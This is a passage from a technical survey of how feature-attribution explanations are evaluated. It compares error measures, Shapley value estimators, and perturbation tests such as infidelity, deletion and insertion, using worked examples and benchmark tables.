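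VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, had an RMSE of 0.81 for positive pixels and 0.36 for negative ones. The 0.36 overstates how well it did, because VarGrad can't produce a negative score and an all-zero map would have done at least as well on those pixels. Yet VarGrad got a perfect 1.00 for negative pixels on a companion measure that resembles precision, because Brandt and colleagues set that measure to 1 when a method marks nothing as negative. Precision should likewise be reported with recall, since a method can score well on precision while missing most of what it should find.

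### Histogram similarity and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Histogram similarity (SIM) and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compare distributions, so they need non-negative scores that sum to one. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed both as measures for evaluating models that predict where people look in an image. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) uses SIM, KL divergence and Pearson correlation to compare explanation maps with known ones. SIM is also the main measure in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' framework.

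If $P$ is the rescaled attribution and $Q$ is the rescaled list of known scores,

$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}.$$

Identical distributions have a SIM of 1 and a KL divergence of 0. Neither formula includes a rule for handling negative scores, and the choice of rule can determine the result. The table shows SIM for our example under three rules.

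| Attribution | Negative scores set to zero | Absolute values | Positive and negative parts kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size or triple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One wrong sign | 0.8 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting negative scores to zero removes the second feature from the comparison, so an attribution of (4, −20, 1, 0) would also get 1. Taking absolute values hides wrong signs. The last column uses a list of eight entries, four for the positive parts of the scores and four for the sizes of the negative parts, all divided by the same total. This keeps the signs and the balance between positive and negative scores. Researchers have to name the approach they used when they report the result.

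Bylinskii and colleagues observe that SIM tends to penalise missing scores more than false ones, even though its formula is symmetric. This happens because SIM divides each attribution's scores by their total. If an attribution is correct except for false scores on irrelevant features, and those false scores add up to half the correct total, SIM is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it instead misses features that account for half the correct total, SIM is 0.5.

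KL divergence is far more uneven than SIM in how it penalizes different errors. In our example, the attributions (4, −2, 1, 1) and (4, −2, 0, 0) both have an RMSE of 0.5, and their SIMs, computed on absolute values, are 0.875 and 0.857. The KL divergence is 0.13 for the first but infinite for the second, because the second gives zero to a feature that contributes.

Software usually adds a small constant to prevent this, but the divergence then depends on the constant. With the formula and constant that Bylinskii and colleagues use (about $2 \times 10^{-16}$), the second attribution has a divergence of 4.74. A constant of 0.001 reduces it to 0.58.

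Bylinskii and colleagues measured this sensitivity on eye-tracking maps for 300 images. They set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero and compared the damaged maps with the originals. Pearson correlation moved 15% of the way from its best value to its value for a uniform map, SIM moved 33%, and KL divergence moved 122%. A map with three quarters of its above-average pixels intact thus scored worse on KL divergence than a uniform one. KL divergence therefore suits readers for whom a missing feature is the worst mistake, but it is a poor choice for methods that deliberately return only a few non-zero scores.

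SIM needs a control of its own, since a uniform map scored 0.33 on these images.

### Unit tests with hand-built networks

*XAI-Units* uses different measures depending on what each test provides. Each of its hand-built networks shows one kind of behaviour. If a network provides exact known scores, the default measure is mean squared error, the square of RMSE. If only a mask is available, the benchmark measures how much attribution falls inside or outside it.

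The table shows the mean squared errors on six tests, averaged over five trials with 1,000 cases each. Sampled Shapley values are averages over random orders of the features.

| Test | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | KernelSHAP | Sampled Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cancelling features | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
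| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Meaningful zeros | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 3.287 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table passes the weighted-sum test. In the cancelling test, one feature can switch off another's effect. The paper's example is a medical model that usually treats a normal temperature as a good sign, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

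Suppose one feature would add 3 to the output, but a second feature cancels it. The benchmark sets the cancelling feature to zero first and then the other, which gives known scores of −3 and 3. The gradient methods give both features zero because the hand-built network's gradient is zero when the features cancel. Exact Shapley values average over both orders, so they would be −1.5 and 1.5. Their RMSE over these two features would be 1.5, even though they are correct by their own definition.

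The interaction test has the same bias. If a category changes a feature's weight from 1 to 3 and the feature's value is 2, the known scores are 6 for the feature and 0 for the category, while the Shapley values are 4 and 2. At least some of the 0.073 error for sampled Shapley values therefore comes from the choice of known scores. KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's much larger errors on the logical tests probably come from estimation.

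Gradient × input does badly on the logical OR test, which the paper attributes to gradients describing only the model's local behaviour. The hand-set weights seem to make this worse, since the method's error drops from 3.287 to 0.066 on an ordinary network trained for the same task. However, the known scores for the trained networks still come from the intended rule, so it is again unclear whether an error comes from the attribution method or from the network.

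The test of meaningful zeros is easier to pass than it sounds. It is meant to check whether methods detect that a value of zero matters, as with a heart rate of zero, and the paper says that such a feature should ideally get a non-zero score. But the printed definition of the known score is the model's output minus its output with that feature set to zero, which is always zero when the feature is already zero. The many errors of 0.000 in that row therefore don't show that the methods detect meaningful zeros.

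A mask measure revealed a software problem. In the benchmark's uncertainty test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. The measure is the mean squared attribution on those features. DeepLIFT's error was 62.9, while every other method's was 0.000. *XAI-Units* traces this to Captum, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the class scores they are computed from, as DeepLIFT's designers had recommended. Applying the step to the class scores reduced the error to 0.000. An all-zero attribution would also get 0.000, because the measure leaves out the features that do affect the probabilities.

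### Matching the measure to the claim

The claims in the table are about the loan applicant from the first example, whose contributions were +5 for income, −10 for debt and −6 for years in the job.

| Claim | Measure to report | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount: "Debt lowered the score by 10 points" | RMSE in the units of the output | Whether the error comes from size, sign or one large miss |
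| Direction of one feature: "Debt lowered the score" | Sign agreement, with the rule for zeros | Size |
| Direction of the whole list: "Debt counted twice as much as income, the opposite way" | Cosine similarity | Overall size, and mistakes on small contributions |
| Order: "Debt mattered most, then years in the job" | Spearman correlation on absolute values, with sign agreement | Size, and which end of the list has the mistakes |
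| Selection: "Debt and years in the job were the two main factors" | Top-k overlap with its chance level, or precision and recall if only a mask exists | Sign, and order and size within the selection |
| Share: "Debt made up about half of the total influence" | SIM, with the treatment of negative scores | Overall size |
| Nothing missing: "No other feature contributed" | Recall, or KL divergence with its constant | False scores, which recall ignores and KL divergence penalises lightly |

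## Low error against exact Shapley values

RMSE is easiest to interpret when the known scores are what the method estimates. KernelSHAP, for example, estimates Shapley values, which we can calculate exactly for a small model. Since the target is not in dispute, the RMSE between the estimated and exact values measures only numerical error.

### The formula and its estimates

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which features can be switched on. Many orders put the same set of features $S$ before feature $i$, and grouping them gives the more common form of the formula:

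$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{d-1}{|S|}}.$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the value function $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are switched on. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of each size, so dividing by it gives every size the same total weight.

Decision trees are an exception to the practical limit of about 20 features for exact calculation. The TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values quickly, so researchers often use tree models to test estimators on larger problems.

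KernelSHAP's regression looks for the scores $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $S$ runs over every subset except the empty and full ones, and the scores must add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

### How the error should fall

The expected squared error of any estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the average error over many runs, and variance is the scatter of the runs around their average. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) note in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that, for independent samples, the standard deviation falls only with the square root of the number of samples. Four times as many evaluations should therefore halve the RMSE of an unbiased estimator.

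The lender who adds 12 points only when an applicant has both a guarantor and collateral is a convenient test case. In a random order, the guarantor gets either 0 or 12 points, with equal probability. The average over $n$ random orders is unbiased and has a standard deviation of $6/\sqrt{n}$. The error for collateral is always the same size with the opposite sign, so the RMSE over repeated runs is also $6/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.6 points after 100 orders and 0.3 after 400.

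Now suppose a faulty method also adds half a point to the guarantor and takes half a point from collateral. Its RMSE is 0.78 after 100 orders and 0.58 after 400, and it never falls below 0.5. On a plot with logarithmic axes, an unbiased estimator's RMSE should follow a line with a slope of −1/2, while a curve that flattens out points to bias or to a mismatch between the estimator and the known scores. (A plot of squared error should have a slope of −1.)

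Good estimators can beat this rate. If they never sample the same subset twice, they reach the exact answer once they have evaluated every subset. Most also use paired sampling, which evaluates each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. In the lender's case, one feature gets 12 points in one order and the other gets 12 in the reverse order, so averaging a single pair gives the exact scores, 6 and 6.

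Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. They split the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2},$$

where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. In the Shapley formula, the weights on $S$ and $S^c$ are equal and opposite, so the even part cancels and contributes nothing to any score. An estimator without pairing picks up the even part as noise.

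### Recent comparisons of estimators

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed which subsets KernelSHAP samples. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets for heuristic reasons. Their version, Leverage SHAP, gives each size the same total probability, which follows from a standard measure of how much each row matters in a regression. They also proved a bound on the error. With high probability,

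$$\frac{\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2} \le \epsilon\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how badly a linear function fits $v$, and the number of evaluations needed grows roughly in proportion to $d/\epsilon$, apart from a logarithmic term. The left-hand side is the square of the relative error introduced earlier, the RMSE divided by that of an all-zero list. The bound therefore has the usual square-root rate, and it is zero when $v$ is exactly linear.

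Musco and Witter ran each estimator 100 times on tree models, with ten evaluations per feature. They report squared errors, so the table shows the square root of each mean as a relative error in per cent.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, basic | KernelSHAP, optimised | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 17 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Adult income | 24 | 10 | 6.4 |
| NHANES health survey | 23 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
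| Communities and crime | 34 | 15 | 12 |

The optimised version of KernelSHAP, from the widely used SHAP library, adds paired sampling and avoids repeats. Those two changes matter more than the new sampling probabilities on three of the four datasets in the table. The paper's headline 50% reduction in error compared with the optimised version is in squared error, equivalent to a reduction of about 29% in RMSE.

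Witter and colleagues combined regression with random sampling. Their method fits a simple function $f$ to the sampled values of $v$, calculates the exact Shapley values of $f$, and then estimates what $f$ missed:

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \widehat{\phi_i(v-f)}.$$

This works because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The variance now depends on the gaps between $v$ and $f$, so it is low when $f$ fits $v$ well. If both steps used the same samples, the gaps would look too small, because $f$ was fitted to close them. The method therefore divides the samples into ten parts. For each part, it fits $f$ on the other nine and estimates the correction on that part, which keeps the result unbiased.

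With 40 evaluations per feature on eight datasets, the version that uses decision trees for $f$ had a mean squared relative error of $1.35 \times 10^{-4}$. Leverage SHAP had $4.57 \times 10^{-4}$, KernelSHAP $8.76 \times 10^{-4}$ and permutation sampling, which averages over random orders, $1.48 \times 10^{-3}$. Taking square roots gives relative errors of about 1.2%, 2.1%, 3.0% and 3.8%. The bike-sharing dataset accounts for more than half of Leverage SHAP's average, so the averages mostly reflect the hardest datasets. With very few evaluations, the trees have too little data to learn from, and the method does worse than KernelSHAP.

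For datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which favours a tree-based estimator. But on the small Adult dataset, where the model was a neural network, the tree version's squared error was still 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

Fumagalli and colleagues built their estimator, OddSHAP, on the odd part alone. It fits trees to paired samples, uses the trees to select the most important interactions, and runs a regression that includes those interactions. The table gives the mean squared error for three of their eight test problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature.

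| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 words | Cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| Trees alone | 0.00036 | 0.00042 | 5.3 |
| Trees with correction | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| Fixed design | 0.0016 | 0.00000064 | – |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

These errors are in squared output units, so they can be compared only within a column. The methods in the second and third rows both fit trees to the value function, and comparing them shows the effect of bias. The second uses the trees' own Shapley values, which may not converge to the correct values however many samples are used. The third adds a correction by Witter and colleagues, which cut the squared error about twelvefold on DistilBERT (a language model that classifies film reviews) and ninefold on the crime data.

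The fixed design is also biased. It evaluates a predetermined set of subsets and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. That assumption seems to hold for the tree-based cancer model, where the design has the lowest error. On DistilBERT, where Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions this large are active, its squared error is 35 times OddSHAP's. An estimator's accuracy on tree models, where exact values are easiest to get, is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a neural network.

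The newest of these estimators, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), chooses its subsets as it goes. It fits a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of each untried subset and how uncertain that prediction is, and then evaluates the pair of subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Rundel and colleagues compared it with six other estimators on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, repeating each run with 30 random seeds. On the 14 problems with the full range of budgets, its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5 for every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It needed up to about half as many evaluations for the same accuracy. On one 13-feature problem its average rank was worse than 3 throughout, and Rundel and colleagues don't know why it does badly on some small problems.

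Choosing subsets also takes time. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG when each evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG has the lower error for the same total time when each evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more. An error is therefore hard to interpret without the evaluation budget and, for adaptive methods, the computing time.

These comparisons measure error against the exact Shapley values of one value function. On tabular data, Fumagalli and colleagues defined that function by averaging over 50 background cases. Because those cases are a sample, an estimator could match the exact values and still differ from the values for the full dataset.

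### Two exact answers for the same model

More background data would remove that difference, but however much data or computing we have, we still need to choose what it means to switch a feature off. For example, the model $f(x) = x_1$ ignores its second feature. Suppose both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and we want to explain the output at $(1, 1)$.

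The interventional (or marginal) approach draws a missing feature independently of the known one, and the observational (or conditional) approach draws it from its distribution given the known one. For normal features with these means and standard deviations, the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$ is the correlation times 1, or 0.8.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
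|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are $(1, 0)$. The conditional ones are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.4.$$

Both lists are exact, and the RMSE between them is 0.4. An estimator that returned $(0.98, 0.02)$ would have an RMSE of 0.02 against the first list and 0.38 against the second. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. In this example, the RMSE between the lists is always half the correlation.

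Chen and colleagues frame the question of which list is right as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. A bank that found a score of 0.4 for a feature its model ignores would have good reason to call the explanation wrong, which favours the interventional list. Shapley values guarantee a score of zero only to a feature that adds nothing to the value function. Under the conditional approach, learning $x_2$ changes the expected output, so $x_2$ can get a nonzero score even though the model ignores it.

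Defenders of the conditional list object to the inputs the interventional approach creates. If the correlation were 0.99, pairing $x_2 = 1$ with a random $x_1$ would mostly produce cases unlike any in the data. A trained network may output anything on such cases, and those outputs would still enter the scores. Conditional values avoid this problem, but they require estimating how every subset of features depends on every other.

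If the two features are always equal, the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ make the same predictions for every real case. At $(1, 1)$, the conditional values are $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both models, while the interventional values are $(1, 0)$ for the first and $(0, 1)$ for the second. Conditional values can be enough for someone who wants to know what information the prediction reflects, but finding out how the model computes it requires interventional values. A study that uses RMSE to measure faithfulness should therefore take interventional values as its known scores.

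### XAI-Bench

On real data, researchers can only approximate the conditional distributions. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by generating data from distributions with known conditional forms. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, draws features from normal distributions, mixtures of normal distributions, or multinomial distributions. In the main experiments, every pair of features has the same correlation, which the researcher can set from 0 to nearly 1. The labels follow a linear rule, a nonlinear additive rule, or one of two piecewise rules.

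(Anyone who builds such a benchmark from the paper should check the formula for the conditional covariance, which as printed adds a term that should be subtracted. In the example above, the variance of $x_1$ given $x_2$ would come out as 1.64 instead of 0.36. This doesn't affect a linear model, which needs only the mean.)

Liu and colleagues then trained models on the data and compared attributions with exact Shapley values, using ten trials per setting. They describe a distance to these values but measure Pearson correlation, so higher is better. The middle column is for a neural network trained on the curved additive rule, with a correlation of 0.5 between features. The last column is for a decision tree trained on a synthetic copy of a wine-quality dataset.

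| Method | Additive rule | Synthetic wine data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 |

L2X selects features that carry information about the output, and breakDown adds features greedily in order of their effect. SHAPR leads partly because it accounts for dependence between features, as the known scores do. Even a perfect run of SHAP would differ from the known scores. The benchmark can also use interventional values, which would be a fairer test of SHAP as an estimator.

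Pearson correlation can miss the difference between the two targets. In the two-feature example, the lists $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ have a Pearson correlation of 1 even though their RMSE is 0.4. The ranking of attribution methods also depends heavily on the measure. On the additive rule, L2X was no closer to the Shapley values than random scores were, yet its infidelity of 0.025 was better than SHAPR's 0.036. At least one of the two measures must therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness in this case.

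### Objections to Shapley values as the standard

Some critics accept that an estimator can reach the exact Shapley values but argue that this is worth little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. Shapley values have both properties. The paper's theorem also requires a rich enough class of models, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the functions involved as complex, with many linear pieces.

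Under these conditions, any behaviour for a feature within a small range around the input can be paired with any score. For each pair, some model in the class has that behaviour in that range, and every complete and linear method gives the feature exactly that score.

This can happen even with a single feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Near the input, one model follows $f(x) = x$ and another follows $f(x) = 2 - x$, so both output 1 at the input. Further away, both bend so that they output 3 at the baseline. A complete method must give the feature a score of $1 - 3 = -2$ in both models, although a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Even with an RMSE of zero, an estimator's scores therefore can't show a loan applicant whether to increase or decrease a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a test of such local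 behaviour can do no better than random guessing if it relies only on the attribution.

Sarpong and Commey cite this work as evidence that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem above is more troubling, because all the complete and linear methods agree on the score and none of them reveals the behaviour. So agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is not reassuring.

Attributions can still be defended against the theorem, which shows that misleading models exist but not how often training produces them. The theorem also covers only conclusions drawn from the attribution alone, so an applicant who wants to know the effect of a small change can make it and rerun the model. *Sum-of-Parts* criticises the result as purely negative and proposes scoring groups of features together instead. But its own theorems do little to defend ordinary attributions, since they show that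 linear attributions fail on simple functions with only one group of correlated features.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and they point to functions where an irrelevant feature gets a larger score than a relevant one. A function of two on/off features can do this:

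| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

At the input $(1, 1)$, knowing that $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the expected output is 0.5 with nothing known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.5 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-1.5)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.5-0.5)+(1-1)\big] = 0.5.$$

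The irrelevant feature gets all the credit. The two features are independent and the Shapley values are exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error can explain this.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure a feature's average effect over the possible orderings. The first feature raises the expected output by 0.5 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.5 when it comes second, so its average effect is zero. The second feature does matter to this function in general, since it decides the output whenever $x_1 = 0$. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The defender's reply justifies Shapley values as a definition, but it means conceding that they are not the right known scores for every purpose. A user who read the zero as "$x_1$ made no difference to this prediction" would be wrong, because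 switching it off changes the output from 1 to 2.

We can also keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The four values become 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the scores become $(1, 0)$, which match the ranking under Huang and Marques-Silva's definition. But scores of this kind always add up to 1, so the loan applicant could not learn from them how the missing 11 points divide among income, debt and years in the job.

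## Testing whether low error means faithfulness

Even an exact match between an attribution and a list of known scores doesn't show that those scores describe the model. A more direct test is to change the model's input, use the attribution to predict how much the output will change, and compare the prediction with the actual change. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure averages the squared error of these predictions over many input changes. Comparing infidelity with RMSE shows when an attribution with low error against known scores also predicts the model's behaviour.

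### Infidelity and RMSE in a linear model

Let $I$ be a random change that we subtract from the input $x$, and let $\phi$ be the attribution. Infidelity is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathrm{E}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The scores work like slopes here. Multiplying each one by the change in its feature and adding up the products gives the predicted change in the output. To test contributions, we first divide each by its feature's distance from the baseline. (With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 for every feature, as in the examples below, the division changes nothing.)

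For a linear model with weights $w$, the true change in the output is $I^{\top}w$, so

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = (\phi-w)^{\top}M(\phi-w), \qquad M = \mathrm{E}[II^{\top}].$$

The matrix $M$, called the second-moment matrix, contains the average product of the changes for each pair of features. Suppose the changes to different features are independent, average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then $M$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and

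$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \sigma^2\lVert\phi-w\rVert^2 = \sigma^2 d\,\mathrm{RMSE}^2.$$

Under these conditions, RMSE against the weights ranks attributions in the same order as infidelity. The table shows what happens to two attributions when the conditions fail. Each attribution is wrong by 1 on both scores, so each has an RMSE of 1.

| Errors in the two scores | Independent changes | Changes with a correlation of 0.9 | Each feature set to zero half the time |
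|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When the two features usually move together, errors of opposite sign almost cancel in the prediction, while errors of the same sign add up. An infidelity of 0.2 is a fair result for someone who will only see the features move together. But if someone changes just one of them, the prediction will be as wrong as the other attribution's.

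The last column uses independent changes with equal variance, but the changes are 0 or 1, so they average 0.5. Tests that only switch features off therefore don't usually meet the conditions, even if the features are chosen independently.

RMSE and infidelity also coincide for a nonlinear model if the test changes one feature at a time. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set each feature to its baseline in turn, with equal probability. Infidelity is then

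$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(\phi_j - [f(x)-f(x\setminus j)]\big)^2,$$

which is the squared RMSE against single-removal scores. A low RMSE against those scores means that the attribution predicts single removals well, whatever the model. It doesn't test any prediction about removing two features together.

### An interaction that no list of scores can describe

A test of the model $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1) sets the first feature, the second feature or both to zero, with equal probability. The output falls from 1 to 0 each time. To predict all three drops, an attribution would have to give each feature a score of 1 while the two scores add up to 1, which is impossible.

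| Attribution | RMSE against the Shapley values | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the Shapley values | 0 | 0.167 |
| (0.667, 0.667) | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| (0.333, 0.333) | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| (1, 1), the single-removal scores | 0.5 | 0.333 |

Infidelity reaches its minimum of 0.111 at (0.667, 0.667), not at the exact Shapley values. Two attributions at the same distance from the Shapley values have infidelities that differ by a factor of three.

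For any model, we can write infidelity as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathrm{INFD}(\phi^*) + (\phi-\phi^*)^{\top}M(\phi-\phi^*), \qquad \phi^* = M^{-1}\,\mathrm{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big],$$

provided that $M$ has an inverse. Here $\phi^*$ is the attribution with the lowest infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues derive in an equivalent form. The first term is the error that remains however well we choose the scores, and it is zero only if some list of scores predicts every change. The second term is a squared distance from $\phi^*$, with $M$ setting the weights.

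So RMSE ranks attributions by infidelity if the known scores are $\phi^*$ and $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Even then, the first term remains when RMSE is zero. A researcher who reports a low RMSE can compute that term separately by measuring the infidelity of the known scores.

The best attribution also depends on which changes we test. Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are each optimal for some choice.

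| Changes to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| One feature at a time set to zero | Single-removal scores |
| Sets of features removed, with the weights that KernelSHAP uses | Shapley values |
| All features moved to the baseline together | Any scores with the correct total |

The test in the last row is very weak. For the product model, an attribution of (5, −4) would have zero infidelity because its scores add up to 1.

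Yeh and colleagues use this freedom to choose more meaningful changes. For images, they remove whole squares, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when the neighbouring pixels remain. But the freedom also means that we can't interpret an infidelity figure without knowing which changes produced it.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many perturbation tests use the attribution only to choose or order features and don't check the predicted amounts. In the table, $s$ is the model's score for the output it gave, such as the probability of the predicted class, and $R$ is the set of features with the highest attributions.

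| Test | Procedure | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove features from the highest-ranked down, recording $s$ after each step | A faster fall |
| Insertion | Start from a blank or blurred input and restore features in the same order | A faster rise |
| Comprehensiveness | $s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$ | Higher |
| Sufficiency | $s(x) - s(x \text{ with only } R)$ | Lower |

Tripling every score in an attribution doesn't change any of these results, because the order stays the same. The tests therefore can't confirm that the scores are the right size, and an attribution can do well on all four and still have a large RMSE.

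The reverse can happen too. Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all are on. Removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They compare three attributions, with $R$ as the top two features.

| Attribution | RMSE against single removals | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
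| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 5.05 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 5.29 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution with no error does worst on both of the other tests. It predicts that removing the third and fourth features together will lower the output by 3, but the output falls by 19. The usual check on the total would give little reason for suspicion, since the scores add up to 18 and removing all the features lowers the output by 20.

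Each attribution comes first on one of the three measures, even though the model is an ordinary one in which switching a feature on never lowers the output. The measures test different claims: that the scores predict the effect of single removals, that the top two features are enough to support the output, and that the output depends on those two features.

### Rankings on AttributionLab's hand-built networks

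A perturbation test can also go wrong because a model may respond erratically to an input with pieces missing. *AttributionLab* measured this problem in 2023. It used handmade images and networks with every weight set by hand, which avoided the blame problem.

In the main setting, each image has patches of several colours on a plain background. The network detects each colour and counts its pixels to find the most common colour. Every patch pixel is equally relevant, and pixels of other colours count against the class being explained. One of the networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, so it resembles a typical small image classifier.

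The researchers ranked attribution methods by their F1 scores against the pixels that support the class. They also ranked the methods by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, the correlation between the total attribution of a set of features and the change in output when that set is removed. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each of these rankings and the F1 ranking.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
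|---|---|---|---|
| Responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The researchers built the network in the first row by adding channels that react to any colour outside the designed set and connecting them at random to the pixel counter. This imitates how trained networks can behave on inputs unlike their training data.

The researchers conclude that perturbation tests are unreliable. The comparison between the rows supports this conclusion, because both networks treat the original images identically, yet every correlation is lower when unfamiliar colours have an effect. However, the rankings cover few methods, so each correlation is only a rough estimate.

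But the erratic response is part of the first network's behaviour. An attribution that reflected it could correctly describe what happens when someone paints a patch an unfamiliar colour, while the known scores only describe images in the designed colours. Some of the disagreement in the first row may therefore arise because the attributions and the known scores correctly describe different things. The known scores are the right reference for a user who will only ever see ordinary images.

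The correlation in the second row is probably only 0.42 because F1 and insertion measure different things. Unfamiliar colours can't explain it. For example, an attribution might give one supporting pixel a score of 1, every other supporting pixel 0.01, and the rest zero. Its order is perfect for insertion, but its F1 is close to zero because its recall depends on the size of the scores. The low F1 reflects a real mistake that insertion can't detect, since the supporting pixels matter equally and should have equal scores.

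Settings also affect the F1 results. Integrated Gradients passed the study's threshold of 0.5 when its baseline was the true background colour, but failed when the baseline was black, a common default. The failure is due to the choice of baseline rather than the method's formula.

As with Carmichael and Scheirer's test, passing on one of these networks doesn't show that a method is faithful on others.

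### The logic traps of Ju and colleagues

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly against existing tests and describe three faulty inferences, or traps.

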